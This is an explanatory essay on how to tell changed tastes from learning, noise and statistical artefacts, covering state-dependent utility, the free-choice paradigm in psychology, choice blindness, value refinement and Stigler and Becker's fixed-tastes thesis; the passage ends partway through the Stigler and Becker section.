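# Telling a change in preferences from learning about fixed preferences

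## Three explanations for one changed choice

Someone who starts choosing differently may have come to value different things. They may instead value the same things and have learned something about how to get them. Or their choices may vary from one occasion to the next even though nothing about them has changed. The usual evidence is the choices themselves, which often fit all three explanations equally well.

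A diner is deciding between a familiar restaurant and a new one. A meal at the familiar place is worth 6 to the diner, on some scale of enjoyment. A meal at the new place is worth 10 if its kitchen is good and 0 if it isn't, and the diner thinks the chance of a good kitchen is 0.5. Decision theorists score an uncertain option by its expected utility, which they calculate by multiplying the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. For the new restaurant, that gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Since 5 is less than 6, the diner goes to the familiar place. A month later, the diner chooses between the same two restaurants and picks the new one.

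Perhaps the diner has read a good review and now puts the chance of a good kitchen at 0.8. The new restaurant is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, which beats 6. Perhaps the diner has learned nothing about the kitchen but now craves the kind of food it cooks, so a good meal there is worth 16 and the restaurant is worth 0.5 × 16 = 8. Or perhaps the values are still 5 and 6, and the diner, like most people, doesn't always pick the better option.

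The first of these is a change of belief. A belief is the probability a person gives to a way the world might be, including how much they will like something. The craving is a change of taste. A taste is how much a person values an outcome itself, whatever they believe about how to get it. In formulas, the utility function represents tastes, here with the numbers 6, 10 and 0. Noise is variation in choices that reflects neither beliefs nor tastes. A preference is a ranking of options, such as the new restaurant over the familiar one, and it depends on both tastes and beliefs. So the review and the craving both change the diner's preference, but only the craving changes a taste.

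Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, notes that economists who apply expected utility usually use "preferences" to mean preferences over outcomes, while decision theorists usually mean preferences over actions. This difference causes a lot of confusion about whether preferences "really" change. Lang and van der Torre, in *From Belief Change to Preference Change*, give two examples that clear it up. Someone wants to eat a plate of sushi, learns that the fish is old, and no longer wants to. They still prefer eating fresh sushi to eating none, and eating none to eating old sushi, so their ranking of complete outcomes hasn't changed. Someone else grows tired of one brand of mustard and starts to like another better, so their ranking of outcomes has changed. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, call preferences like the one about the plate of sushi derived, because they depend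 on information, and the preferences underlying them fundamental. Researchers disagree about whether fundamental preferences ever need to change to explain behaviour, and *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* examines the economist Gary Becker's view that fixed and universal tastes are enough.

### Why choices cannot separate belief from taste

The review and the craving both lead to 8, and other numbers would allow the same kind of match, because for any change of belief there is a change of taste that produces exactly the same choices. The proof of this takes two lines.

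Call the ways the world might be "states", and let p(s) be the probability the diner gives to state s. Let u(x, s) be the utility of getting outcome x in state s, and let an option f yield the outcome f(s) in that state. Now suppose that beliefs move from p to q while tastes stay put. The expected utility of f becomes

Σ q(s) · u(f(s), s) = Σ p(s) · [ q(s)/p(s) · u(f(s), s) ].

The right-hand side is the expected utility of f for somebody whose beliefs stayed at p and whose utilities in each state grew or shrank by the factor q(s)/p(s). These two people give every option the same score, so they choose alike from every menu. (The argument needs p(s) and q(s) to be above zero in every state.)

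For the diner, the factor is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 in the good-kitchen state and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 in the bad one. A good meal goes from 10 to 16, as in the craving story, and a bad meal stays at 0. Applied strictly, the formula also makes a meal at the familiar restaurant worth 9.6 if the rival's kitchen is good and 2.4 if it is bad, which still averages 6. That is a strange taste, and we don't need to assume it if the two restaurants are the only options, because values of 16 for the good meal and 6 for the familiar one are enough to explain the choice. But for the taste explanation to match the belief explanation on every conceivable option, the rescaling has to apply to everything that might happen in the good-kitchen state, including receiving money.

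Economists have long known this problem as state-dependent utility. Jacques Drèze took it up in his 1958 doctoral dissertation, and describes probabilities and utility scales as "jointly, but not separately, identified". Choices can reveal only their products, because the two enter the calculation only when multiplied together. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, built a theory meant to recover both, and Karni has kept raising the issue with decision theorists ever since. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) repeats the warning that a high value may come from a high perceived likelihood or from a high utility.

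Here a quantity is "identified", as Lewbel (2018) defines the term in *The Identification Zoo*, if unlimited data of the kind at hand, together with a model, would determine it uniquely. Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they predict exactly the same data. According to Dufour and Hsiao (2006), a quantity is identifiable when all observationally equivalent explanations give it the same value. By that test, the product of probability and utility is identifiable from the diner's choices, but probability and utility separately are not. Recording ten thousand dinner decisions would not help, because it would only add more data of the same kind. Lewbel also insists that identification always requires a model, even in a pure experiment, so data without assumptions are never enough.

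Researchers have drawn doubtful conclusions by overlooking this. Manski gives an example from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts the division or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters took this as evidence of a taste for fairness. Manski works out the best offer for six imaginary proposers, one for each combination of two utility functions (one selfish, one that gives both players' payoffs equal weight) and three sets of beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six offer exactly half, including two who are entirely selfish but expect a low offer to be rejected.

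### Choices that vary by themselves

Noise needs a model too, and the usual one is the logistic or Boltzmann choice rule. For two options it sets the probability of choosing the new restaurant at

1 / (1 + exp(−β · (value of new − value of familiar))),

where β, the sensitivity, measures how closely choices track values. At β = 0 the diner might as well toss a coin, and as β grows the better option wins nearly always. With β = 0.5 and values of 5 and 6, the formula gives about 0.38. So a diner whose tastes and beliefs never move will still pick the new restaurant on roughly 38% of occasions, and the exact sequence in the example, a refusal followed by an acceptance, will turn up in 0.62 × 0.38, or about 24%, of pairs of visits. One switch is weak evidence that anything has changed.

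The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the rule in 1959 from the requirement that the odds between two options shouldn't depend on which other options are available. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) describes it as the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. The rule also underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's comparisons of their outputs. Pitis points out that Luce's requirement fails when options resemble each other. Suppose the familiar restaurant opens an identical branch across the street. The rule counts the branch as a third option, so the new restaurant's share drops from 38% to 23%, although the diner has no reason to like it any less. An analyst who trusted the rule and overlooked the branch would wrongly infer that the diner had changed.

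The rule also leaves some things out. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a separate lapse rate for choices that ignore the values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) stresses that the rule describes a failure to optimise and does not model learning; representing someone who learns requires adding an estimate of the rewards that improves with time. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object to treating β as one fixed number, because human errors often lean in a predictable direction. A diner who avoids every new restaurant after one bout of food poisoning makes the same error each time, which random scatter describes poorly.

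A longer record of choices helps to distinguish noise from a real change in value. If the new restaurant's value has risen to 8, the logistic rule predicts that it will get about 73% of visits instead of 38%. A change in β alone could not produce that share, because lowering β raises it at most to one half. But a single meal at the new restaurant tells the diner a lot about the kitchen, so the diner makes later choices with different information. Frequencies also depend only on β multiplied by the difference in value, so 73% fits both a β of 0.5 with a difference of 2 and a β of 1 with a difference of 1. (A no-free-lunch theorem in AI research extends this kind of ambiguity to the whole relation between what people value and how well they pursue it.) The review and the craving both predict 73%, so even a long record cannot distinguish them.

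### A bet on the kitchen

Offering the diner a bet can break that tie. Suppose an inspector is about to publish a verdict on the kitchen, and someone sells a ticket that pays $10 if the verdict is good. Suppose also that a dollar is worth the same to the diner whatever the verdict. Then the most the diner will pay for the ticket is $10 times their probability that the kitchen is good, which came to $5 at the start. If a review has raised that probability to 0.8, the maximum rises to $8. If the diner has only acquired a craving, it stays at $5, because craving the food doesn't make a cash ticket worth more. If nothing has changed, it also stays around $5, perhaps with some scatter.

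This result depends on the assumption about dollars. Suppose a dollar is worth 1.6 to the diner when the kitchen is good and 0.4 when it is bad, the factors from the proof. A diner who still believes 0.5 expects a benefit of 0.5 × 1.6 × 10 = 8 from the ticket and gives up 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1 for each dollar of its price. The most the diner will pay is therefore $8, the same as after the review. A fair objection is that a restaurant's quality changes the value of money this much for hardly anyone, although a good kitchen nearby does make money slightly more useful.

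Assuming that money is worth the same to someone whatever happens is much harder to justify when more is at stake. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, imagines a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think his chance of recovery is 0.9. But she might well value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If it is worth twice as much to her then, her indifference implies a probability of about 0.82. If it is worth three times as much, the probability is 0.75.

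Her other bets could sometimes show whether money is worth the same to her in both cases. Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, discusses several versions of a similar case, in which a Mr Smith bets on whether his wife will survive an operation. In one version, her death would make him cautious, so that x dollars would be worth only √x to him rather than x. With $100 at stake, he would rather bet on an event that has a probability of 0.1 and can happen only if she lives than on her death, which he thinks has a probability of 0.5 (a value of 10 against 5). With $9 at stake, he prefers the reverse (0.9 against 1.5). No single set of probabilities can explain both choices if money has the same utility in every state, so the choices show that this assumption is false. In another version, her death would halve the worth of every dollar. His bets are then consistent with the assumption,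 but they suggest that he thinks survival twice as likely as death, when he thinks the two equally likely. No further choices among bets would correct this. Baccelli concludes that the assumption of equal worth is partly non-empirical, which seems right.

Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory is the standard way to infer probabilities from choices, knew about the problem. Robert Aumann had raised it with him in correspondence, and Savage replied, according to Tsakas, that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

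Several better methods have been proposed. The most direct is to ask people for their probabilities, which Manski recommends and a growing number of economists do, although Koşar and O'Dea note that almost all structural models of people's decisions still use only choice data. Asking works to the extent that people can and will report their beliefs. Another method is to ask what someone would choose if the probabilities were given. *Subjective Probabilities for State-Dependent Continuous Utility* (1987) credits Karni, Schmeidler and Vind with showing that such hypothetical preferences are enough to recover a person's actual probabilities. The diner, for example, could be asked where they would eat if they knew that the chance of a good kitchen was exactly 0.5. Someone swayed by a review would say the familiar place, and someone with a craving would say the new one. This method requires trusting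 an answer about an imaginary situation.

Drèze prefers choices that people actually face, and looks for ones in which the probabilities shift. His example is a sailor planning an Atlantic crossing as a storm builds. The sailor can take on a volunteer crew, which lowers the risk of losing the mast if the storm comes, or wait for tomorrow's forecast, which changes the odds of meeting the storm. An observer can work out the sailor's probabilities and utilities separately from how the sailor values bets under these different odds, provided that having a crew aboard doesn't change what money is worth to the sailor in each state.

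Tsakas adds a side event in which the person has no stake. Suppose the new restaurant's owner tossed a coin to decide which of two chefs to hire, and the diner knows about the toss but not the result. Bets on the chef that count only if the kitchen proves good compare money with money in a single state, so the value of money in that state cancels out. Suppose those bets imply a 0.6 probability that the first chef was hired, and bets that count only if the kitchen proves bad imply a probability of 0.1. The coin fixes the overall probability at 0.5, so the probability of a good kitchen must be 0.8, because 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. This requires that the diner not care which chef is cooking once the quality of the kitchen is settled. Tsakas acknowledges replacing one assumption with another that is easier to defend, much as economists do when they use instrumental variables.

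Baccelli thinks that any complete solution must draw on preferences that go beyond choices, whereas Tsakas gets his result from ordinary bets. They disagree less than they seem to, since both need something that the original choices don't supply. The one partial exception comes from giving up expected utility. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, shows that choices often identify utilities and beliefs uniquely under some other models, designed for people who are unsure of the probabilities, but this result depends on which model is assumed.

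### Which choice was the mistake

Even if all three explanations fit the data, whether a review or a craving changed the diner's mind matters a great deal for judging the first choice, though it may matter little for predicting the next one.

If an accurate review caused the switch, the diner can look back on the earlier refusal as a blameless mistake, because by the tastes the diner held all along, the new restaurant was worth 8 and the familiar one 6. If the review was a paid advertisement, the later choice is the mistake. In both cases, whether a choice was mistaken depends partly on a fact about the kitchen. If a craving caused the switch, neither choice was a mistake, because the familiar restaurant suited the diner on the first evening and the new one suits the diner now. If the switch was noise, the later choice is a mistake that lowers the diner's expected utility by 1. An AI assistant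 that books the diner's tables should go back to the familiar restaurant if the switch was noise, and book the new one if the review or a craving caused it. It should also try to find out whether the review was honest, which matters only if the review caused the switch.

We can judge a dinner by the person's tastes that evening, because the dinner is over by the end of it. Choices with later consequences are harder to judge. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) considers a person who gathers information now and makes a decision later, when their tastes may have changed. It discusses whether to use their original utility function or the changed one to judge how well they did. The original seems right if they gave in to temptation, while the changed one seems right if they fell ill or became a parent. The paper's model represents both kinds of change as a new weight on one attribute of the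 options, so the choices it predicts can't show which function to use.

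## The free-choice experiment in psychology

In the restaurant example, the review or the craving led to the new choice. Psychologists have long suspected that choosing something also makes people like it more. Most of their evidence comes from the free-choice experiment, in which people rate some items, choose between two of them, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's usually falls. For about fifty years, most psychologists took this as proof that choosing changes preferences. Then two critics pointed out that people whose preferences never change can produce the same result.

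### Brehm's experiment

The design dates from 1956, when Brehm reported an experiment with 225 women at the University of Minnesota in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*. Each student thought she was helping with consumer research. She rated eight articles, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 (not at all desirable) to 8 (extremely desirable). As payment, she could choose one of two articles to keep. The experimenter claimed to have drawn the pair at random but had picked it based on her ratings. She had always rated one article fairly high, and the other either nearly as high or two to three points lower. The experimenter boxed the article she chose, tied it with string and put it with her belongings. The student then rated all eight again with the articles out of sight.

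After a close choice, the chosen article's rating rose by 0.26 points on average and the rejected one's fell by 0.66, so the gap between them widened by 0.92. After an easier choice it widened by 0.62. Psychologists call this widening the "spreading of alternatives", or spread for short. Among students who read a short report on both articles before rating them again, the spread was 0.79 after a close choice and 0.11 after an easier one. Thirty other students were given an article instead of choosing one, and their average rating of it stayed the same, so simply owning an article couldn't explain the chosen article's gain.

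Brehm was testing a theory by Leon Festinger, who supervised the work. According to Festinger, someone who picks the toaster still knows what was good about the radio, and this knowledge clashes with the decision. People find this clash, which he called cognitive dissonance, unpleasant, and they can relieve it by thinking better of the toaster and worse of the radio. The clash should be worst when the two were nearly equal before the choice, which would explain why close choices produced more spread. The theory leaves open whether beliefs or tastes change. The student might persuade herself that the radio would break within a year, or she might stop caring about music.

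Two details of the analysis became important later. Brehm knew that ratings are imprecise, and corrected for this by measuring how ratings changed between the first and second occasions for articles that nobody had to choose between. He also left out the 48 students who chose the article they had rated lower.

### The choice as evidence

Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that spread is no evidence of a change in preferences. A rating is an imperfect report of how much someone likes a thing. A person who gives two items the same rating may still like one of them a little more, and will probably choose that one. The second ratings reflect the same likings, so they will tend to favour the same item. When researchers sort the items into "chosen" and "rejected", they are partly sorting them by how much the person already liked them.

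Suppose two posters get equal first ratings. In truth the person likes one of them better by 1 point, and it is equally likely to be either. When asked to choose, people pick the poster they like better 80% of the time. Suppose also that the second ratings are accurate. In 80% of cases the chosen poster then comes out 1 point ahead of the rejected one, and in the other 20% it comes out 1 point behind. The expected gap is

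0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

The gap was zero in the first ratings and is 0.6 in the second, although nobody's liking for anything has changed. Random errors in the second ratings would make individual gaps vary, but the average would still be 0.6 as long as the errors averaged zero. The expected gap would be zero if people chose by tossing a coin, and 1 if they always picked the poster they liked better.

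The calculation does not depend on the choice coming before the second rating. If people rated the posters twice before choosing one, and a researcher then looked back at the ratings of the poster each person chose, the expected gap would still be 0.6.

Chen and Risen's argument assumes that ratings and choices both partly reflect preferences, and that ratings do so imperfectly. These assumptions are hard to dispute. Brehm's correction doesn't remove the selection effect, because it uses only an article's first rating to estimate how much its rating will move. Among articles with the same first rating, the ones that people go on to choose are more likely to rise. Leaving out the 48 students who chose the lower-rated article doesn't remove the effect either, because it excludes the people whose second ratings were likely to narrow the original gap, while the gift group keeps its share of them.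 Brehm did check the 48 and found that their ratings had moved, if anything, towards the article they chose. Dissonance theory predicts this, but the selection effect would also produce it.

The same mistake is easier to see in a study with no second ratings. In 2007 Egan, Santos and Bloom gave four-year-olds three stickers that they seemed to like equally. Each child chose one sticker (A) over another (B), then chose between B and the third sticker (C). The children took B only 37% of the time. The researchers had expected 50% if preferences were stable, and concluded that rejecting B had made the children like it less. They found a similar pattern in capuchin monkeys choosing between sweets. But Chen and Risen point out that 50% is the wrong figure. There are six ways to rank three stickers, and A is above B in only three of them: A-B-C, A-C-B and C-A-B. B is above C in only one of those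 three. So children with fixed preferences who always chose the sticker they liked more would take B a third of the time. Children who sometimes chose carelessly would take it somewhat more often, so 37% is about what we should expect if their preferences didn't change.

### Choosing after the second ranking

Chen and Risen then ran the experiment in both orders. In their first study, 80 students at the University of Chicago ranked fifteen art prints, and each student chose between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th. Half chose before ranking the prints again, as in the usual design. The other half ranked the prints twice and then chose, so the choice could not have affected their rankings.

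The spread was 2.20 places in the usual order and 1.75 places in the group that chose last. Both were far above zero, and the difference between them was well within chance. Chen and Risen considered whether the group that chose last might have been justifying its own first ranking. If so, the 7th print should have gained on the 9th for everyone, but among the eleven people who would later choose the 9th print, that print had already gained an average of 3.36 places on the 7th. They also compared only those who chose the 7th print in the usual order with everybody in the other group, as an older study would have done. This gave a statistically significant effect (p = 0.046), which readers would have taken for dissonance.

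In the first study, people made twelve choices and expected to receive only one of the prints they picked, so they had little reason to justify any particular choice. The second study made dissonance more likely because its 100 students knew they would get the print they chose and not the other. The spread was 1.94 places in the usual order and 0.94 when the choice came last. The artefact therefore accounted for about half of the spread found with the usual design. The remaining half fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

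Chen and Risen also wanted to rule out the possibility that the rankings measured preferences perfectly but the preferences drifted during the session. They reasoned that if the second ranking were a perfect measure, the first would not help predict the final choice once the second was known. They report that it did help, but their counts from the first study don't support this. Of the 31 people whose second ranking favoured the print they had first ranked 7th, 28 (90%) chose that print. Of the nine whose second ranking favoured the other print, eight (89%) chose that one. The first ranking therefore added almost nothing to the prediction.

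Nine people are too few to rule out that some of the movement was real. Someone might have liked Chagall less for ten minutes. If so, the spread in the second group wasn't purely noise, but choosing still didn't cause it, because nobody had chosen yet. The control order can show whether the choice caused a change, but not that preferences stayed fixed.

### How much artefact, and in which direction

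A computer simulation can hold preferences fixed by construction, which no experiment can do. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) simulated participants, each with a fixed "true" liking for each of 80 items. Each rating, on a ten-point scale, was the true liking plus a random error, and each choice tended to favour the item with the higher true liking. They ran this simulated experiment 10,000 times.

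Pairs with equal first ratings spread apart. Pairs whose first ratings differed by more than two points hardly did, because we learn little when someone chooses an item they already rated far above the other. When both items were attractive, the spread came mostly from a fall in the rejected item's rating. When both were unattractive, it came mostly from a rise in the chosen item's rating. Dissonance theory predicts all these patterns, because it holds that people have to explain away rejecting something good or accepting something bad, and have nothing to explain after an easy choice. Psychologists had often cited such patterns as support for the theory.

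Izuma and Murayama also varied the amount of random error at each stage. More error in the first ratings enlarges the artefact, since the person's true liking for items with equal ratings can differ more. More error in the choice shrinks it, because the choice is weaker evidence of what the person likes. They found that error in the second ratings also shrinks it, because it masks the difference between the items. In the poster example, second-rating errors that average zero leave the expected gap at 0.6, so the masking presumably comes from the ends of the scale, where error can move a rating in only one direction.

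This is a problem for studies that compare the spread in two groups of people, or under two sets of instructions. Important choices might produce more spread than trivial ones because they arouse more dissonance, or because people choose more carefully when it matters. Researchers had also reported that patients with amnesia show spread after choices they can't remember, and inferred that dissonance doesn't require memory. But people in Chen and Risen's control order also showed spread, and they had no choice to remember because they ranked the prints for the second time before choosing.

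Besides arguing that the design can mislead, Chen and Risen offered a theorem that under their three assumptions, fixed preferences will always produce a positive spread on average. Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed in 2015, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, that the theorem is false. The proof assumes that if one item leads by some number of points in the first ratings, it will lead by the same number, on average, in the second. But when two ratings are far apart, part of the gap is usually error, so the next pair of ratings will usually be closer together.

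The posters can illustrate this as well. Suppose the person really likes the first poster better by 1 point, but the first ratings exaggerated and put it 2 points ahead. People again choose the one they like better 80% of the time, and the second ratings are accurate. For those who choose the first poster, the lead of the chosen item falls from 2 to 1, a spread of −1. For those who choose the second, the chosen item goes from 2 points behind to 1 point behind, a spread of +1. The average is

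0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi give a full model with the same feature. One item's true value is 1, 2 or 3 with equal chance, and the other's is 2, 3 or 4. Ratings are sometimes off by one point in either direction, and people sometimes choose the item they like less. When the second item leads by 2 in the first ratings, the expected spread is always negative. If ratings are one point too high 20% of the time and one point too low 20% of the time, and choices are wrong 20% of the time, their formulas give an expected spread of about −0.15.

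Alós-Ferrer and Shi also showed that part of the theorem holds. If the first ratings are exactly equal, as in the first poster example, fixed preferences always produce a positive spread, given mild assumptions (chiefly that equal ratings don't guarantee equal liking, and that the errors at different stages are independent). If the first ratings are unequal, the spread can be positive or negative. They agree that the design is invalid, because a sound test of whether choosing changes preferences should show no effect when preferences are fixed.

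They still think the old experiments are informative as a group. If the artefact can be negative, then decades of almost uniformly positive results suggest that something besides the artefact contributed to them, unless researchers left their negative results unpublished. This argument seems weak, because researchers interested in dissonance deliberately choose pairs with close ratings, where the artefact tends to be positive. And although the theorem was wrong, Chen and Risen did find the bias it described in their own studies, where the spread for prints two places apart was positive in people who hadn't yet chosen.

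### What survives

Researchers then improved the design. Some used the control order and subtracted the spread they found there, while others prevented the choice from carrying any information about preferences. Izuma and Murayama describe a 2010 study in which Sharot and colleagues told people that the names of two holiday destinations would flash up too briefly to read, and asked them to choose one. The screen actually showed only nonsense strings, for two milliseconds. People afterwards gave higher ratings to the destination they believed they had chosen, but their ratings didn't change when a computer chose for them.

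Izuma and Murayama pooled four results from corrected designs and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. An earlier analysis of 18 uncorrected studies had found an effect of 0.61. The corrected estimate rests on only four results, several of them borderline individually. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 studies with 2,191 participants, all using versions of the experiment designed to avoid the artefact. They found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.49. Several methods of analysis, one of them Bayesian, supported the same conclusion, and they found no evidence that selective publication could explain it.

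Checks for publication bias can miss it, but it would take a great many unpublished studies with no effect to explain away an effect of this size across 43 studies. A more serious worry is that some of the corrections may not have worked. Izuma and Murayama had doubts about one method, in which people never choose between the two items being compared. Instead, one item is paired with something the person rated higher, so it will probably be rejected, and the other with something rated lower, so it will probably be chosen. Researchers who keep only the cases that turn out this way are again selecting cases by what people chose, and rejecting an item, even for a slightly better one, is still evidence that a person doesn't like it much. Keeping every case, whatever people chose, avoids this problem, and the effect remained when researchers did so. So choosing probably does change later ratings,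 by roughly two thirds as much as the uncorrected studies suggested.

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 40 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. For six of the pairs, the experimenter then handed participants a photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In three of those six, the experimenter had secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. Participants noticed only about a third of these swaps, even counting those they mentioned when questioned at the end. The rest of the time, they gave reasons for preferring a face they had just rejected.

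The participants later saw the same pairs again. They repeated their original choice in 93.3% of the ordinary trials but in only 56.6% of the trials with a swap. At the end they rated every face separately on a ten-point scale. They rated the face they had originally chosen 1.2 points higher than the other face for the ordinary trials, and 0.2 points higher for the swapped ones. Selection can't explain this difference, because the experimenters distributed the swaps at random, so strong and weak preferences should have been equally common in both kinds of trial.

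People repeated their original choice 43.8% of the time when they had not noticed the swap, compared with 82.5% when they had. These figures need more caution, because a person with a strong preference is more likely both to notice a swap and to choose the same face again. Sorting the trials by detection therefore brings back the kind of bias that Chen and Risen warned about, so the comparison that includes all the trials is safer.

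Looking longer at a face can make it more attractive, and a swap gives people more time to look at the face they rejected. Johansson and colleagues tested this in a second experiment by openly giving some participants the rejected face to look at for ten seconds. These participants later repeated their original choice 78.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% for participants who experienced a swap. Extra viewing time may contribute to the effect, but it doesn't explain the whole effect.

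Johansson and colleagues prefer self-perception, an explanation that the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s. On this account, people don't know their own tastes perfectly and infer them partly from what they see themselves do. Someone who believes she picked the face on the left concludes that she must like it. This changes her belief about her own tastes, and in the swapped trials the evidence for that belief is false. Dissonance theory makes nearly the same predictions, so the two have been hard to tell apart. In related work, the team found that people's pupils widened only when they noticed a swap, and took this as a sign that the unnoticed swaps caused no discomfort.

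Johansson and colleagues also question whether people have the "true" preferences that Chen and Risen's argument presupposes. Participants repeated their choices 93.3% of the time, which suggests firm preferences, yet a card trick made their choices much less consistent. One could reply that the participants had no preference between the faces, but Johansson and colleagues object that similar tricks work on people's opinions about moral and political questions, and few of us would say that half the population has no opinions on those. A more modest reply is that people may have weak preferences between the faces of strangers, and that some of the 93.3% may come from remembering the first choice. A weak preference can be real and still change in response to what seems like good evidence about oneself.

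### Sharper estimates or new tastes

A third possible explanation, besides dissonance and self-perception, is value refinement. Someone rating a hundred snacks has only a rough idea of how much they would like each one. When they have to choose between two that seem about equal, they think harder, and their estimates improve. Their later ratings differ from the earlier ones because they are better informed. Here the person making the choice learns about their own fixed tastes, whereas in the artefact only the researcher learns something from the choice.

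If refinement produces the spread, the spread should appear while people are still deciding. Lee and Holyoak (2023) tested this in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*. They asked 178 people to rate pictures of snacks on a 100-point scale, choose between 50 pairs, and rate the snacks again. One group chose in the ordinary way, by clicking on a picture. A second group had to rate both snacks side by side before clicking, and a third group only gave these ratings, with the higher one counting as their choice. In the side-by-side ratings, before anyone had reported a choice, the spread was already 4.0 points in the second group and 6.5 in the third. By the final ratings it had fallen to about 2 points in both, the same as in the group that chose in the ordinary way.

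Lee and Holyoak admit that people could have made up their minds silently and then set the sliders to match. People in the third group also had a reason to exaggerate, since their ratings were the only way to register a choice, which may be why their figure is higher. But this exaggeration can't explain why some of the spread remained in the final ratings.

The authors also argue that the spread can't be a statistical artefact, partly because it was larger when people chose faster, more confidently and more in line with their ratings. This evidence is weaker than it looks. Suppose someone has always much preferred one of two snacks but happened to rate them similarly at first. That person will choose quickly and confidently, and the second ratings will be further apart, without any refinement.

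A better argument comes from comparing two kinds of inconsistency. In each group, about 9% of choices contradicted the first ratings and agreed with the second, while about 6% did the opposite. If values were fixed and both sets of ratings equally noisy, the two kinds should be equally common. The difference was larger for hard choices (21% against 10% in the ordinary group), but Lee and Holyoak picked out the hard choices by their first ratings, and this selection makes those ratings less informative. The figures for all choices don't have this problem, and they suggest that the second ratings were more accurate. However, people might have become better at rating snacks with practice, whether or not they had chosen between them.

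*Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets* (2025) extends the search for refinement from pairs to choices among three options, and describes the latest research as favouring refinement over its rivals. *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* (Lee and Pezzulo, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how refinement might happen. In its example, someone rates a chocolate bar and an orange equally high because both are tasty. When they have to choose between the two, they can't decide on taste, so they start to think about health and choose the orange. They still have health in mind when they rate the orange again, and they give it a higher rating.

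To see whether such a process would produce the observed pattern, Lee and Pezzulo simulated the choices of 457 participants from two earlier experiments. They used drift-diffusion models, in which evidence for each option builds up with random fluctuations until one option is far enough ahead. The simplest model used a single overall value for each snack. The second used separate streams of evidence for pleasure and nutrition, and the third also allowed these streams to begin at different times. All three produced more spread after hard choices than after easy ones, as in the real data. Only the models with separate streams also reproduced the known pattern that spread is larger when the options have different strengths, like the chocolate and the orange.

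Lee and Pezzulo conclude that there is no need to invoke dissonance after the choice. Their simulations show that spread can arise without dissonance, but not that dissonance doesn't occur. The models also overestimate the spread after hard choices, giving between 0.23 and 0.31 on a scale where the real figure was 0.08. The highest figure came from the simplest model, in which the value of each snack never changes and all the spread comes from random fluctuation, so a model's ability to produce spread isn't by itself evidence for refinement. The simulations also stop at the choice and treat the evidence accumulated by then as the second rating, which assumes that people carry that evidence over when they rate the snacks again.

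None of the three models includes a change of taste as an alternative explanation, and the orange shows how hard it would be to test for one. The person may have always cared about health but overlooked it when rating the orange on its own, in which case they have corrected an estimate. Or comparing the two snacks may have made them care more about health, which is a change of taste. Either way, health counts for more in the second rating, and the orange's rating rises by the same amount.

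Refinement is also hard to reconcile with the experiments in which people only believed they had chosen. Nonsense strings contain no information about holiday destinations, so thinking about them couldn't have improved anyone's estimate. Self-perception or dissonance explains that result better. The card trick is less clear evidence against refinement, because participants looked for reasons to like the swapped face while holding it, and may have noticed attractive features they had missed. Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of believing one has made a choice from the effect of explaining it. The remaining 0.40 may well reflect both deliberation before the choice and inference from it afterwards.

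Measuring how much people enjoy what they chose would give better evidence than asking them to rate its picture again. Suppose researchers let half of a group choose between the chocolate and the orange, asked the other half only to rate them, and then gave everyone an orange to eat. Those who chose the orange should enjoy it more than similar people who ate it without choosing first if choosing changes tastes, but not if it only sharpens people's estimates of what they like. The comparison group should include only people who would have chosen the orange, and the researchers could identify them only by asking them to choose afterwards, as Chen and Risen did with the prints.

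## Stigler and Becker's claim that tastes never change

When someone rates an orange more highly after choosing it, psychologists can ask whether the person has a new taste or a better estimate of an old one. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, urged economists to stop using new tastes to explain anything. People usually quote the title, Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes", to end an argument. Stigler and Becker suggested instead that we don't argue about tastes for the same reason we don't argue about the Rocky Mountains: neither changes from year to year or differs from person to person. On this view, an economist who sees behaviour change should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, including prices that no shop displays.

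### A listener who improves with practice

Their main example comes from the economist Alfred Marshall, who had remarked that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker answered that the taste could stay exactly the same. In their model, people use goods, time and skill to produce the things they really value, which the paper calls commodities. A listener's utility is U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation, Z is everything else, and the function U never changes. The listener produces appreciation from hours of listening, t, and a stock of skill, S:

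M = M(t, S).

More skill makes each hour more productive. The stock grows with past appreciation and with education, E:

S this year = h(M last year, M the year before, …, E).

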